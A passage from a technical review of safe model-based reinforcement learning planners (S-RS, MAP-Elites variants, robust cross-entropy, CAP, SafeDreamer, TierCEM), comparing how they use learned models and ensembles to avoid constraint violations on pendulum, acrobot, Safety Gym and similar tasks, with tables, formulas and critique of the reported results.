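The comparison included unconstrained random shooting (RS), CEM, and the robust cross-entropy planner of Liu and colleagues, which also checks safety. Of the three model-free methods compared, constrained policy optimization (CPO) builds the safety limit into each policy update, while the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and the related method PPO adjust a penalty on the safety cost during training. The evolutionary planners MAP-Elites, S-ME and PS-ME are described below.

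The rewards in the table are averages per step over the second half of training. "Time unsafe" is the percentage of steps spent in the unsafe region, and the ± values are 90% confidence intervals.

| Method | Pendulum: reward | Pendulum: time unsafe (%) | Acrobot: reward | Acrobot: time unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-RS | −2.09 ± 0.09 | 0.35 ± 0.63 | 1.35 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 1.05 |
| S-ME | −2.20 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.57 | 1.64 ± 0.01 | 1.10 ± 1.22 |
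| PS-ME | −2.27 ± 0.17 | 0.58 ± 0.52 | 1.65 ± 0.01 | 1.42 ± 1.62 |
| Robust CEM | −6.12 ± 0.15 | 0.63 ± 0.64 | 1.68 ± 0.01 | 2.01 ± 1.40 |
| RS, no constraint | −2.70 ± 0.14 | 1.49 ± 1.00 | 2.07 ± 0.01 | 24.8 ± 8.3 |
| MAP-Elites, no constraint | −2.53 ± 0.19 | 3.01 ± 2.78 | 2.12 ± 0.02 | 25.6 ± 7.9 |
| CEM, no constraint | −2.99 ± 0.15 | 1.59 ± 0.89 | 2.12 ± 0.02 | 24.9 ± 8.9 |
| CPO | −6.06 ± 0.04 | 1.73 ± 0.92 | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 5.43 ± 1.74 |
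| PPO, Lagrangian | −4.10 ± 0.12 | 2.05 ± 1.75 | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 3.70 ± 1.94 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | −7.02 ± 0.03 | 1.31 ± 0.91 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 4.20 ± 2.00 |

On the acrobot, the constraint clearly reduced time unsafe, from 24.8% to 1.1%, or from about 50 steps per episode to about two, and the intervals are far apart. Mean reward fell just as clearly, from 2.07 to 1.35. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the unconstrained planner earned much of its reward above the limit. But the other safe planners earned 1.64 or more, so S-RS lost more reward than the constraint required.

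The pendulum result is weaker. Time unsafe fell from 1.49% to 0.35%, but if the two estimates are independent, the difference is $1.14 \pm 1.18$ percentage points, which just includes zero. The interval for S-RS also extends below zero, which is impossible for a percentage of time, so the normal approximation behind these intervals is rough here. The constraint probably helped, but the experiment was too small or too noisy to be sure.

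S-RS also earned more reward on the pendulum than the unconstrained planner, −2.09 against −2.70, and the intervals don't overlap. A constraint only removes options, so it can't raise the best achievable reward, and the unconstrained planner must have been missing good plans. The team suggests that the unsafe region effectively halves the search and pushes the agent towards the better side for swinging up. This guidance could matter a lot with only 100 short random sequences. They call for further experiments before anyone relies on the effect.

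S-RS did less well early in training. Over the first 15% of training on the pendulum, it was unsafe 1.23% of the time, hardly better than the 1.36% of unconstrained random shooting. This is unsurprising because the safety check depends on a model trained on little data at that stage. On the acrobot, the early figures were 1.85% for S-RS and 10.85% for unconstrained random shooting. Part of that gap may exist because an unconstrained agent starts breaking the limit as soon as it learns to swing the tip up high.

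The model-free methods had higher early violation rates on the acrobot, between 4.0% and 4.4%. The difference in the number of violations, which matters more on a real machine, was larger still. S-RS took about 1,600 steps to reach a reward of 1.6, while PPO, the fastest model-free method, took about 24,000. At their early rates, that comes to roughly 30 unsafe steps for S-RS and 960 for PPO.

The comparison with CEM may be uneven. Both cross-entropy planners are set to 20 sequences and 10 elites, against 100 sequences for S-RS, but the number of rounds isn't listed. Kégl and colleagues ran CEM for five rounds and counted the total. If the planners here also ran five rounds, with 20 sequences in each, they had 100 samples too. If they ran only one, they had a fifth as many as S-RS. Either way, keeping half of the candidates as elites is a weak selection. But sample size can't fully explain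 why robust CEM failed on the pendulum, since plain CEM scored −2.99 there with the same settings.

### Searching over small policies instead of action lists

The other two planners in Guided Safe Shooting build on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). MAP-Elites divides a space of possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best solution it has found for each cell, whereas an ordinary optimiser looks for one best solution overall. It then picks stored solutions, changes them at random, and stores a changed version if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there. This preserves very different solutions, and changing one of them may eventually lead to a better one.

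In the planning version, each candidate is a small neural network that maps the predicted state to an action. Safe MAP-Elites (S-ME) starts with 25 random networks and rolls each one forward in the learned model. It then creates five new networks per round until it has tried 100, the same number as S-RS. Within each grid cell, it keeps the network with the lowest predicted safety cost and uses reward to break ties.

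S-ME creates new networks only from "parents" with zero predicted cost, and favours those with high reward. If there are too few, it adds random networks to make up the number. Pareto Safe MAP-Elites (PS-ME) first chooses parents for which no other candidate is better on reward or cost and at least as good on the other. In the five-candidate example, S-ME could choose C, D or E as parents. PS-ME would start with A, B and C, because C has higher reward than D and E at the same cost, while A and B have higher reward than C but also higher cost. PS-ME can therefore build on a promising but unsafe plan, which is useful when the search has found hardly any safe ones.

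On the acrobot, both MAP-Elites planners earned clearly more reward than S-RS (1.64 and 1.65 against 1.35), with no detectable difference in safety. On the pendulum, S-RS had the best average reward, although its interval overlaps with theirs. Paolo and colleagues report that S-RS was also significantly safer on the pendulum (p < 0.05). That is hard to reconcile with the averages, which were 0.35% for S-RS and 0.63% and 0.58% for the other two, with intervals extending more than half a percentage point either way. Early in training the order was reversed, with S-RS at 1.23% and the MAP-Elites planners at about 0.6%.

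A likely reason the networks did better on the acrobot is that they can react as the tip moves. When the tip nears the limit, a network can switch to a torque that slows it down, while a random sequence of torques does so only by luck. S-RS would then find few safe candidates near the limit and keep the tip lower than it needs to. This explanation fits the rewards, but the experiments don't test it. The team also points out that the networks' search space doesn't grow with the horizon, whereas each extra step adds another action to an S-RS sequence. That can't be the main reason at a horizon of 10, because the acrobot's networks have 83 weights and an S-RS plan has only about ten actions.

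The grid also requires someone to choose by hand which features of a behaviour define the cells. With 100 candidates and 2,500 cells, at most 4% of the grid can be filled, so candidates must rarely compete for the same cell.

### How a violation gets past the check

Paolo and colleagues state that the method's main limitation is that a wrong model can easily lead the agent into unsafe states. S-RS has no protection against this because it uses one model, predicts one future per candidate, and tests for safety without a margin, so a predicted height of 2.99 counts as perfectly safe.

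On the acrobot, the ranking makes this worse. Because reward is height, the highest-ranked "safe" candidate tends to have a predicted path close to the limit. Suppose the model's error in the tip's peak height has a standard deviation of 0.05. A plan with a predicted peak of 2.80 is four standard deviations below the limit and will almost never cross it, while a plan with a predicted peak of 2.95 will cross it about 16% of the time. Both pass the check, but S-RS usually selects the second because its predicted reward is higher. Treating 2.9 as the limit would remove most of these missed violations but sacrifice some reward.

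Paolo and colleagues report only the total, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 1.1% comes from violations the model failed to predict. Some may come from steps at which all 100 candidates were unsafe, and some from plans that were safe for ten steps but left the acrobot moving too fast to stop. Running S-RS on the exact dynamics, as Kégl and colleagues did for the unconstrained planner, would have separated model error from the other causes.

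### Rejecting unsafe trajectories during training

A planner can also check for safety while training a policy, instead of when choosing each action. Zwane, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues at University College London and Chalmers University of Technology did this with a Gaussian process in *Safe Trajectory Sampling in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a distribution over the functions that could have produced the data. Many methods of this type approximate the distribution of predicted states at each step with a bell curve, which can misjudge how likely the extremes are. Zwane and colleagues avoid that approximation by sampling trajectories directly.

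Each round of training has four steps, which Zwane and colleagues set out as follows:

1. Draw complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and run the current policy on each one.
2. Reject every trajectory that breaks a constraint.
3. Estimate the expected return from the remaining trajectories and adjust the policy to increase it.
4. Run the new policy, add the data and refit the model.

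Both methods discard predicted violations, but S-RS rejects different action sequences under one model, while this method rejects trajectories of one policy under many plausible models. A policy that is safe under the average prediction but unsafe under some of the alternatives will therefore produce rejected samples. The weakness is that an average over the surviving trajectories doesn't reflect how many the method rejected. A policy with 10 survivors out of 100 and an average return of 50 scores higher than one with 95 survivors and an average of 45. Unless something else discourages frequent violations, training can favour the riskier policy.

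The team trained a policy on a simulated robot arm to reach a target beneath an overhead obstacle, then ran it on a physical arm without further tuning. The arm did not violate its constraints. This goes further than the simulated pendulum and acrobot experiments, though a reaching task with one fixed obstacle is an easy test. The trained policy also acts without planning ahead, so it has no run-time check for situations that training did not cover. S-RS checks for predicted violations at every step, which is an advantage if the model is good enough.

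Later methods mostly try to supply the margin that S-RS lacks. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) derives its safety constraint from adaptive conformal prediction, which sets error margins from the model's past errors. If 95% of recent height predictions on the acrobot were off by less than 0.08, a planner could use 2.92 as its limit and widen the margin if errors grew. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) replaces the single predicted path with reachable sets, which are meant to contain every state the system could reach. It computes them only where an ensemble's predictions have low uncertainty, and assumes that those predictions are unbiased. Vignola and colleagues enforce the constraint jointly across a finite set of sampled models, so a plan no longer passes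 just because one model predicts that it is safe.

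## Learned constraints and a worst case over several models: the robust cross-entropy planner

S-RS needs an exact cost function, which often nobody can write down. A delivery robot in a furnished room has sensor readings and, after a collision, a signal that something went wrong, but no formula connects the two. In 2020, Liu and colleagues built a planner for such cases, the robust cross-entropy method (RCE). It learns the constraint as well as the dynamics, and it tests every candidate sequence on several learned models instead of one.

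### Planning with an ensemble

RCE borrows its modelling approach from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planner by Chua and colleagues that uses an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network trains on its own resampled copy of the log, which has as many transitions as the original, drawn at random with replacement. Each copy therefore omits about 37% of the transitions and repeats some of the others. The networks' predictions are similar where the log has plenty of data, but can differ widely where it has little.

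Trajectory sampling turns these differences into a range of predicted futures. For each candidate sequence, the planner makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. It assigns each particle to one of the five networks and moves it forward step by step, drawing each next state from the distribution the network outputs. Depending on the version, a particle either keeps its network for the whole plan or switches to a random network at every step.

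When each particle keeps the same network, the planner can separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a cart brakes, and one network's particles stop 1.9 to 2.1 metres ahead while another's stop 2.9 to 3.1 metres ahead. The spread within each network is predicted noise, and the one-metre gap between the networks is epistemic uncertainty.

PETS uses CEM to search for the plan with the highest return, averaged over all particles. On the half-cheetah task, it matched the final performance of two model-free methods, using 8 times less data than soft actor-critic and 125 times less than PPO. Chua and colleagues also swapped its parts one at a time and found that the choice of model affected performance more than how the planner carried uncertainty forward. A single deterministic network did worst.

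Those results are about reward, and average return is a poor test of safety because a plan can have the highest average even if one network in five predicts a collision. Liu and colleagues kept the ensemble but changed how the planner uses it. They trained four networks for a simple point robot and five for a car, each on 80% of the data. Because they treat the simulator as deterministic, each network predicts a single next state rather than a distribution, and each candidate plan gets one predicted future per network. They also tried dropout, which varies a single network's predictions by randomly switching off parts of it, but the ensemble's predictions were better.

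### Learning what counts as a violation

RCE uses a classifier to identify unsafe states in those futures. Liu and colleagues train it on recorded states and their violation signals using LightGBM, a library that builds decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Their classifier has 400 trees with 12 leaves each.

Violations are rare in the data. If 1% of the recorded states are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 99% of the time but never detects a violation. The team therefore stores safe and unsafe states separately and caps the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training.

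The classifier needs examples of violations, and Liu and colleagues describe two situations where collecting them is tolerable. In one, a violation is undesirable but not dangerous, as when a tomato-picking robot damages some tomatoes. In the other, the robot learns from old accident data or in a simulator before deployment.

Their test also made the constraint fairly easy to learn. They replaced the simulated lidar readings with the relative coordinates of nearby objects and removed some noisy sensors. With coordinates, recognizing an unsafe state takes little more than checking whether something is too close. Doing so from a camera image would be much harder.

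### The mean for reward, the worst case for cost

For a candidate sequence $A = (a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})$, each of the $B$ networks predicts its own states $\hat s^{\,b}_1, \dots, \hat s^{\,b}_H$. RCE averages the reward over the networks but takes the highest cost that any of them predicts at each step:

$$R(A) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(\hat s^{\,b}_{t+1}), \qquad C(A) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \beta^t \max_{b}\, c(\hat s^{\,b}_{t+1}).$$

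Here $c$ is the learned classifier, which outputs 0 or 1. The planner plans eight steps ahead, with discount factors $\gamma = 0.98$ for reward and $\beta = 0.4$ for cost.

Suppose plan A has an average return of 20, but one of four networks predicts a violation at $t = 5$. Plan B has a return of 12, and no network predicts a violation. RCE gives A a cost of $0.4^5 \approx 0.01$ and B a cost of 0. If RCE accepts only plans with zero cost, it picks B.

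The maximum applies to each step separately. If one network predicts a violation at $t = 2$ and another at $t = 5$, both count, even though no single network predicts both. This can make a plan look worse than it does under any one model, but it doesn't change whether the plan is free of predicted violations.

With a threshold of zero, the low discount has no effect on which plans pass, but it would matter a great deal if some cost were acceptable. A violation at the last step, $t = 7$, adds only $0.4^7 \approx 0.0016$ to the total. With a threshold of 0.01, a plan with violations at both of the last two steps would pass with a total of 0.0057.

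Liu and colleagues don't give a number for the threshold, but their description suggests zero. Their planning problem requires zero cost at every step, and the planner falls back on the lowest-cost plans only when every sample breaks a constraint. OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning methods, includes its own version of RCE with an adjustable cost limit. This version doesn't discount costs, and it scales a plan's total cost up to an episode of 1,000 steps. One predicted violation in an eight-step plan therefore counts as 125, so any limit below 125 rules out the plan, no matter when the violation occurs.

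### Choosing elites from the feasible set

RCE searches in rounds, like ordinary CEM, and changes only the choice of elites. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw 500 candidate sequences from the current normal distribution.
2. Compute $R$ and $C$ for each one.
3. Collect the candidates that pass the constraint check, which form the feasible set.
4. If the set is not empty, take the 12 with the highest reward as elites, or the whole set if it has fewer than 12.
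5. If the set is empty, take the 12 candidates with the lowest cost.
6. Refit the distribution to the elites.

The search ends after about eight rounds, or sooner if the elites become nearly identical. The planner then acts on the best plan it has found, not on the mean of the elites. An earlier method by Wen and Topcu chose elites in a similar way, but it averaged the cost and mainly optimised policies without a dynamics model.

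The discount of 0.4 in step 5 ranks plans differently from the 0.99 in S-RS. A violation at the first step counts as 1, while violations at all seven later steps add up to only about 0.67. RCE therefore ranks a plan that is unsafe from the second step onwards above one that is unsafe only at the first. This leaves time to replan, but it can also rank a plan that leads deep into an unsafe area above one that would cross its edge quickly.

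Step 4 works poorly when very few candidates are safe. If only one of the 500 passes, it becomes the only elite, and the refitted distribution has no spread. The search then stops, even if much better safe plans exist nearby. OmniSafe's version avoids this by filling the elite set with the lowest-cost candidates, safe or not, whenever fewer candidates pass than the number of elites. That keeps some variety, but the next distribution is partly based on unsafe plans.

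### Violations in the first 10,000 steps

Liu and colleagues tested RCE in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach a series of goals without entering marked hazard areas or touching vases. They used a point robot and a four-wheeled car at two levels of difficulty, the second with more obstacles. They ran every method with three random seeds.

The main comparison was with CEM and random shooting planners that subtract a penalty from the reward for each predicted violation. These used the same kinds of dynamics models and classifier. Random shooting used 5,000 samples per decision, and each CEM planner used roughly 4,000. The table gives the average number of violations during the first 10,000 steps of training.

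| Task | RCE | CEM with penalty | Random shooting with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The penalised planners had 11 to 20 times as many violations as RCE on the easier tasks, and about 3 to 6 times as many on the harder ones. The paper gives no spread for these totals and uses only three seeds, but a difference this large on all four tasks is unlikely to be luck. RCE earned slightly less reward, as expected when the fastest route to the goal goes through the hazards.

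The team's stated aim was "near-zero" violations. That fairly describes the easier tasks, where the robots were in violation on 0.07% to 0.16% of steps, but it overstates the result on Point Goal 2, where the figure was 2.3%.

The model-free methods needed far more data than the planners. On Point Goal 1, Liu and colleagues report that the planners converged after 5,000 steps and TRPO after 4 million. They call the planners 80 times more efficient, but the ratio of those figures is 800. The constrained model-free methods, CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO, also needed a target cost set in advance, and their reward dropped sharply when the target was low.

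The totals in the table reflect both the search method and the data it collects, because a better planner collects different data, which changes its models and may improve later plans. A workshop version of the paper, *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2021), includes a test that changes only the search method and keeps the learned dynamics models, the classifier and the random seed fixed. RCE again had the lowest cost. Around step 1,000, the robot reached a difficult layout where the costs of both penalised planners jumped, while RCE had no violations but lost some reward. This supports the claim that the search itself is safer, though it is a single test on the easiest kind of task.

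The weaker results for RCE in the experiments of Paolo and colleagues involved a much smaller search, with 20 samples instead of 500.

### When the models make the same mistake

The worst-case rule works only if at least one model predicts the violation. Suppose a plan would break the constraint, and each of four models misses this 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all four miss it is $0.2^4 = 0.16\%$. If they always err together, the probability is 20%, the same as with one model.

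A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose that in 10% of cases the log contains nothing relevant and every model is wrong, and that in the other 90% each model errs independently, often enough to make its overall error rate 20%. All four then miss the violation about 10% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because they have the same gap in their data.

The networks in RCE can easily all be wrong at once, because they have the same structure and learn from the same log. Each trains on 80% of the log, so any two share at least 60% of it. If the robot has never driven fast near a vase, none of the networks has been trained on what happens. Different starting weights may still lead to different predictions, but nothing ensures that any of those predictions is right.

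All the networks also rely on the same classifier. The maximum in the cost formula is over dynamics models, so it protects against mistakes about where the robot will end up, but not against the classifier labeling an unsafe place as safe. Every predicted future that passes through that place would get the same wrong label. An ensemble of classifiers would be an obvious extension.

Even when errors are independent, searching through many plans makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes the check. If all 500 candidates in a round are unsafe and each has an independent 0.16% chance of passing by mistake, there is a 55% chance that at least one passes. If only one passes, RCE would treat it as the only feasible plan and choose it. In practice, similar plans tend to produce similar errors, so the true figure may be lower, but the error rate for the chosen plan can still be higher than the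 rate for each candidate.

The rule can also reject safe plans. If each of four models independently predicts a violation for 5% of safe plans, RCE rejects about 19% of the safe plans. With ten models, it would reject about 40%. A larger ensemble is therefore safer but more restrictive, and in a tight space it can leave the planner with no feasible plan.

### Filters and penalties

The penalised planners in the Safety Gym comparison rank plans by

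$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(\hat s_{t+1}) - \lambda\, c(\hat s_{t+1})\big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a violation. Liu and colleagues object that reward and safety often pull in opposite directions. When a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, the robot may oscillate near the edge of the hazard.

Ignoring the discount, the earlier plans A and B have returns of 20 and 12. If all four models predict one violation for A, any penalty $\lambda$ above 8 makes B the better plan. If only one of the four predicts it, the average cost is 0.25, and $\lambda$ has to exceed 32. The worst-case filter rejects A in both cases and doesn't require choosing $\lambda$.

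In CEM, the choice of elites can make the problem worse. Suppose only 3 of the 500 candidates are safe and the planner selects 12 elites. Even with a very large penalty, the other 9 elites are unsafe, and the refitted mean lies mostly among them. The next round then samples more from the unsafe region, so the search can drift away from the safe plans it found. RCE instead refits to the 3 safe plans alone.

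The experiments don't show how much of RCE's advantage comes from this. Liu and colleagues say only that $\lambda$ is large. If it were large enough, a penalised planner would rank plans almost as S-RS does, lowest cost first, and much of the gap would need another explanation. The penalised planners also used an expected cost instead of a worst case, and discounted it at 0.98 instead of 0.4. Running RCE with an average cost, or the penalised planners with a worst-case cost, would have shown which change mattered most.

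### Penalties that adapt to real violations

A filter has its own drawback, because its strictness stays the same however good or bad the models are. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the filter but add a margin that changes during training. Their method, CAP, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost before it applies the constraint check:

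$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $u$ measures how uncertain the model is about a state and action, and $\kappa$ sets how much that counts. A plan through unfamiliar states can therefore fail the check even if the model predicts no violation. After each episode, CAP compares the real total cost $J_c$ with the limit:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

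$\kappa$ rises when the agent goes over the limit, making the planner more cautious, and falls when the agent stays below it, allowing the planner to earn more reward.

There is a proof behind the idea. Ma and colleagues show that if the added penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error everywhere, any policy that passes the inflated check also respects the limit in reality. For a system with a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$, they derive a value of $u$ that achieves this with probability $1-\delta$:

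$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\ln\!\Big(\frac{4|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\Big)\cdot\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{8n}}.$$

Here $n$ counts how often the agent has already tried action $a$ in state $s$.

This bound is too cautious to use directly, as the team acknowledges. They tested CAP on a grid of 64 cells with four actions, where the formula gives roughly $8.9/\sqrt{n}$ at $\delta = 0.05$. The model error can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has tried an action about 80 times in the same cell. The agent collected 15,000 samples in the whole experiment, an average of about 59 for each combination of cell and action. CAP therefore uses $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ and adjusts $\kappa$, which gives up the guarantee.

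It still worked well on the grid. Over 100 random versions of the task, with 30 policies in each, none of the adaptive planner's policies broke the limit. Without the penalty, an average of 10 of the 30 policies broke it. The final returns were almost the same, 0.49 and 0.50.

For continuous systems, CAP searches with constrained CEM and an ensemble of five networks. In one test, a half-cheetah had to keep its speed cost below 152, about half the average speed of an unconstrained expert. Training lasted 100 episodes.

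| Planner | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive $\kappa$ | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| $\kappa = 10$ | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| $\kappa = 1$ | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| $\kappa = 0.1$ | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| $\kappa = 0$ | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| CEM, no constraint | 2,331 | 344 | 78.7 |

The constraint check without a penalty did not reduce the number of episodes over the limit, although it lowered the speed. A fixed $\kappa$ of 1 was perfectly safe but earned a quarter less return than the adaptive planner, and with $\kappa$ fixed at 10, the robot didn't learn to run. A fixed value can work, but an engineer would have to find it by trial and error, with violations along the way. Two constrained model-free methods, FOCOPS and the Lagrangian version of PPO, went over the limit in about 20% and 11% of their 1,000 training episodes, compared with under 2% for CAP.

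Ma and colleagues treat the planner with $\kappa = 0$ as the same as Liu and colleagues' planner, but the match is loose. The planner Ma and colleagues describe doesn't take a maximum over models, and it limits a running total of speed rather than single unsafe steps. The 80 violations are therefore good evidence against trusting an average prediction, but weaker evidence against the worst-case rule.

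CAP did less well when the limit was zero. In a racing game with images as input, the car had to avoid any skid, and the adaptive planner still broke the limit in 93 of about 200 episodes, against 184 without the penalty. With $\kappa$ fixed at 1, the planner broke it in only 30, but the car hardly learned to drive, with a return of 6 compared with 22. When $d = 0$, the real cost can never be below the limit, so the update rule can never lower $\kappa$, even if early mistakes push it too high.

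For the half-cheetah, CAP sets $u$ to the largest spread that any network predicts. This spread is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, as Chua and colleagues had warned. In the racing game, CAP uses the disagreement between models, which suits its purpose better.

### Filters combined with penalties

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combines a filter with an adaptive penalty on the cost itself. It learns a world model from images or ordinary sensor data and searches it with constrained CEM. Some candidates come from the usual normal distribution and others from a policy trained to maximise reward, which speeds up the search.

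The planner scales each candidate's predicted cost up to the length of a full episode and compares it with the limit. If too few candidates pass, it ranks all of them from lowest to highest cost. Otherwise, it keeps only those that pass and ranks them by $R - \lambda C$. It adjusts the weight $\lambda$ based on the costs of real episodes.

Penalising cost can still help among plans that have passed the filter, because the filter and the penalty use different estimates. The filter uses only predicted costs within the horizon, while $C$ also includes a learned estimate of the costs that follow. If two plans both stay clear of a hazard for the next few steps but one ends up heading straight at it, the penalty can separate them. Huang and colleagues use both estimates because either can be wrong. They report nearly zero cost on tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, including tasks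 with only camera input. They also offer a version that trains a safe policy inside the world model and doesn't search at run time, because the search can be too slow for real-time control.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) adapts the threshold instead. Its method starts with a strict limit on predicted cost and allows more risk as the agent learns. It also switches between the planner and a separately trained safe policy to reduce the effect of model errors. The paper reports near-zero violations on a range of control tasks.

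### Is an uncertain plan a dangerous one?

CAP needs an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, which multiplies the number of predictions. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates it with a single network. In evidential deep learning, a network outputs a distribution over possible predictive distributions, so one pass estimates both noise and epistemic uncertainty. The planner uses MPPI and lowers the weight of plans with high predicted cost or high uncertainty, using two separate multipliers that adapt during training.

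In a navigation task with a simulated car, this estimate recognised situations unlike the training data markedly better than a stochastic ensemble did. On Safety Gymnasium, the planner stayed within its limits more often than the model-free and other model-based methods it was compared with, and had lower total costs. The extra computation was modest. These results suggest that an ensemble isn't the only practical way to build a margin into a sampling planner.

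All of this assumes that uncertain plans are more dangerous, which isn't always true. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), penalties on the dynamics model's uncertainty raised a planner's collision rate from 26% to 34%. The paper reports 200 runs for a related test. If each of these rates also comes from 200 runs, the 95% interval for the increase is about −1 to 17 percentage points, so it is uncertain whether the penalties did harm, but there is no sign that they reduced collisions as expected.

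One plausible explanation is that uncertainty measures how unfamiliar a state is, and an unfamiliar state can be harmless. A robot that has often driven close to obstacles may predict those situations well but be uncertain about an empty corner it has never visited. A penalty on uncertainty would then push it back towards the obstacles. The paper proposes using signals from the surroundings instead, such as the smallest lidar distance and the time until a collision. RCE's worst case depends less on the assumption that uncertain states are dangerous, because disagreement between its models counts against a plan only if at least one of them predicts a violation.

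## When no plan meets every constraint: ranking constraints by priority

When every candidate sequence fails the constraint check, S-RS and RCE fall back on the plans with the lowest predicted safety cost. With several constraints, a single total doesn't show which constraint a plan would break. If a cart must either leave its lane for ten steps or scrape a shelf for two, and each violating step counts equally, the planner will choose to scrape the shelf because that plan has the lower total.

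### Feasibility first, reward second

An early version of this fallback is the constrained cross-entropy method (CCE), which Wen and Topcu, in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2018. A journal version followed in 2021. CCE searches over policies, so each candidate is a set of weights for a small neural network. The method runs each policy several times and estimates its expected reward $G$ and its expected constraint value $H$, which must not exceed a limit $d$. Each round has four steps:

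1. Draw $n$ policies from the current distribution and sort them by $H$, lowest first.
2. If fewer than $k$ of them satisfy $H \le d$, keep the $k$ with the lowest $H$ as elites, whatever their reward.
3. Otherwise, keep the $k$ feasible policies with the highest $G$.
4. Refit the distribution to the elites, giving more weight to those with a high $G$.

RCE switches to ranking candidates by reward as soon as one is feasible. CCE and OmniSafe's version of RCE switch only when there are enough feasible candidates to fill the elite set.

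Wen and Topcu prove that, under technical conditions, the search converges with probability 1 to an equilibrium of a differential equation. The equilibrium may be only a local optimum, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the constraint. In their experiments, a simulated robot with short-range sensors had 30 steps to find a goal region. They tested four pairs of reward and constraint, starting from policies that broke the constraint. CCE found feasible policies in all four cases, whereas CPO needed far more samples or converged to an infeasible policy. However, CCE does not keep the robot safe during training. Even when it started from a feasible policy, it left the feasible region early in training and returned later.

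All four constraints required the robot to reach the goal. The first, for example, required it to arrive in at least half of its runs. A robot that stood still was therefore infeasible, so prioritizing feasibility also prioritized the task. This no longer holds when the constraints cover only safety and the goal appears only in the reward.

### TierCEM: relax the constraint that blocks

In October 2026, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, replaced the single total with an order of priority. Their planner, TierCEM, needs a margin $m_n$ for each constraint $n$, which is positive if a candidate satisfies the constraint and zero or negative if it doesn't. For an obstacle, the margin can be the smallest distance to its edge over all planned steps, counted as negative inside the obstacle. Starting from the full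 set of candidates $\mathcal{K}_0$, the planner applies the constraints from the most to the least important:

$$\mathcal{K}_n = \{k \in \mathcal{K}_{n-1} : m_n(k) > 0\}.$$

If constraint $n$ removes every remaining candidate, the planner returns to $\mathcal{K}_{n-1}$ and ranks those candidates by $m_n$:

```
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    draw N candidate sequences from the current distribution
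    K <- all N candidates
    for n = 1 to the number of constraints:
        r <- n
        passed <- candidates in K with m[n] > 0
        if passed is empty: leave the loop
        K <- passed
    elites <- the M candidates in K with the largest m[r]
    refit the distribution to the elites
take the best elite of the last round
execute its first few actions
```

Suppose a pallet blocks a cart's lane. The planner draws six candidates and keeps two elites.

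| Candidate | Obstacle margin (m) | Lane margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| B | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| C | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| D | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| E | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| F | +0.60 | −1.10 |

If the obstacle constraint comes first, plans D, E and F pass the first filter. None of them stays in the lane, so the planner returns to these three and ranks them by lane margin. The elites are D and E, which miss the pallet and leave the lane by the least. If the lane constraint comes first, A, B and C pass the first filter, but the obstacle filter removes all three. The elites are then C and B, which hit the pallet.

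Other rules would pick plans that hit the pallet, even though nobody had decided that the lane matters more. A rule that maximises the sum of the two margins picks B and A. A rule that minimises the largest violation picks C and B, because 5 centimetres into the pallet is a smaller violation than 20 centimetres out of the lane.

TierCEM has no separate reward. If any candidates remain after all the filters, TierCEM ranks them by their margin on the last constraint. The goal therefore has to be expressed as one of the constraints, such as "progress", whose margin is positive when the plan ends closer to the goal than it began.

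The planner also ignores everything ranked below the first constraint it can't meet. If the cart had a speed limit in third place, the limit wouldn't affect the choice between D, E and F. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) avoids this in exact MPC. Its solver takes the constraints in order of priority, finds the smallest possible violation of each and holds it at that level, so lower-priority constraints still affect the plan. The solver resolved six levels of conflicting constraints in real time in a driving application, but it requires linear constraints, which a neural network model generally can't provide.

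### Twenty runs past a blocked lane

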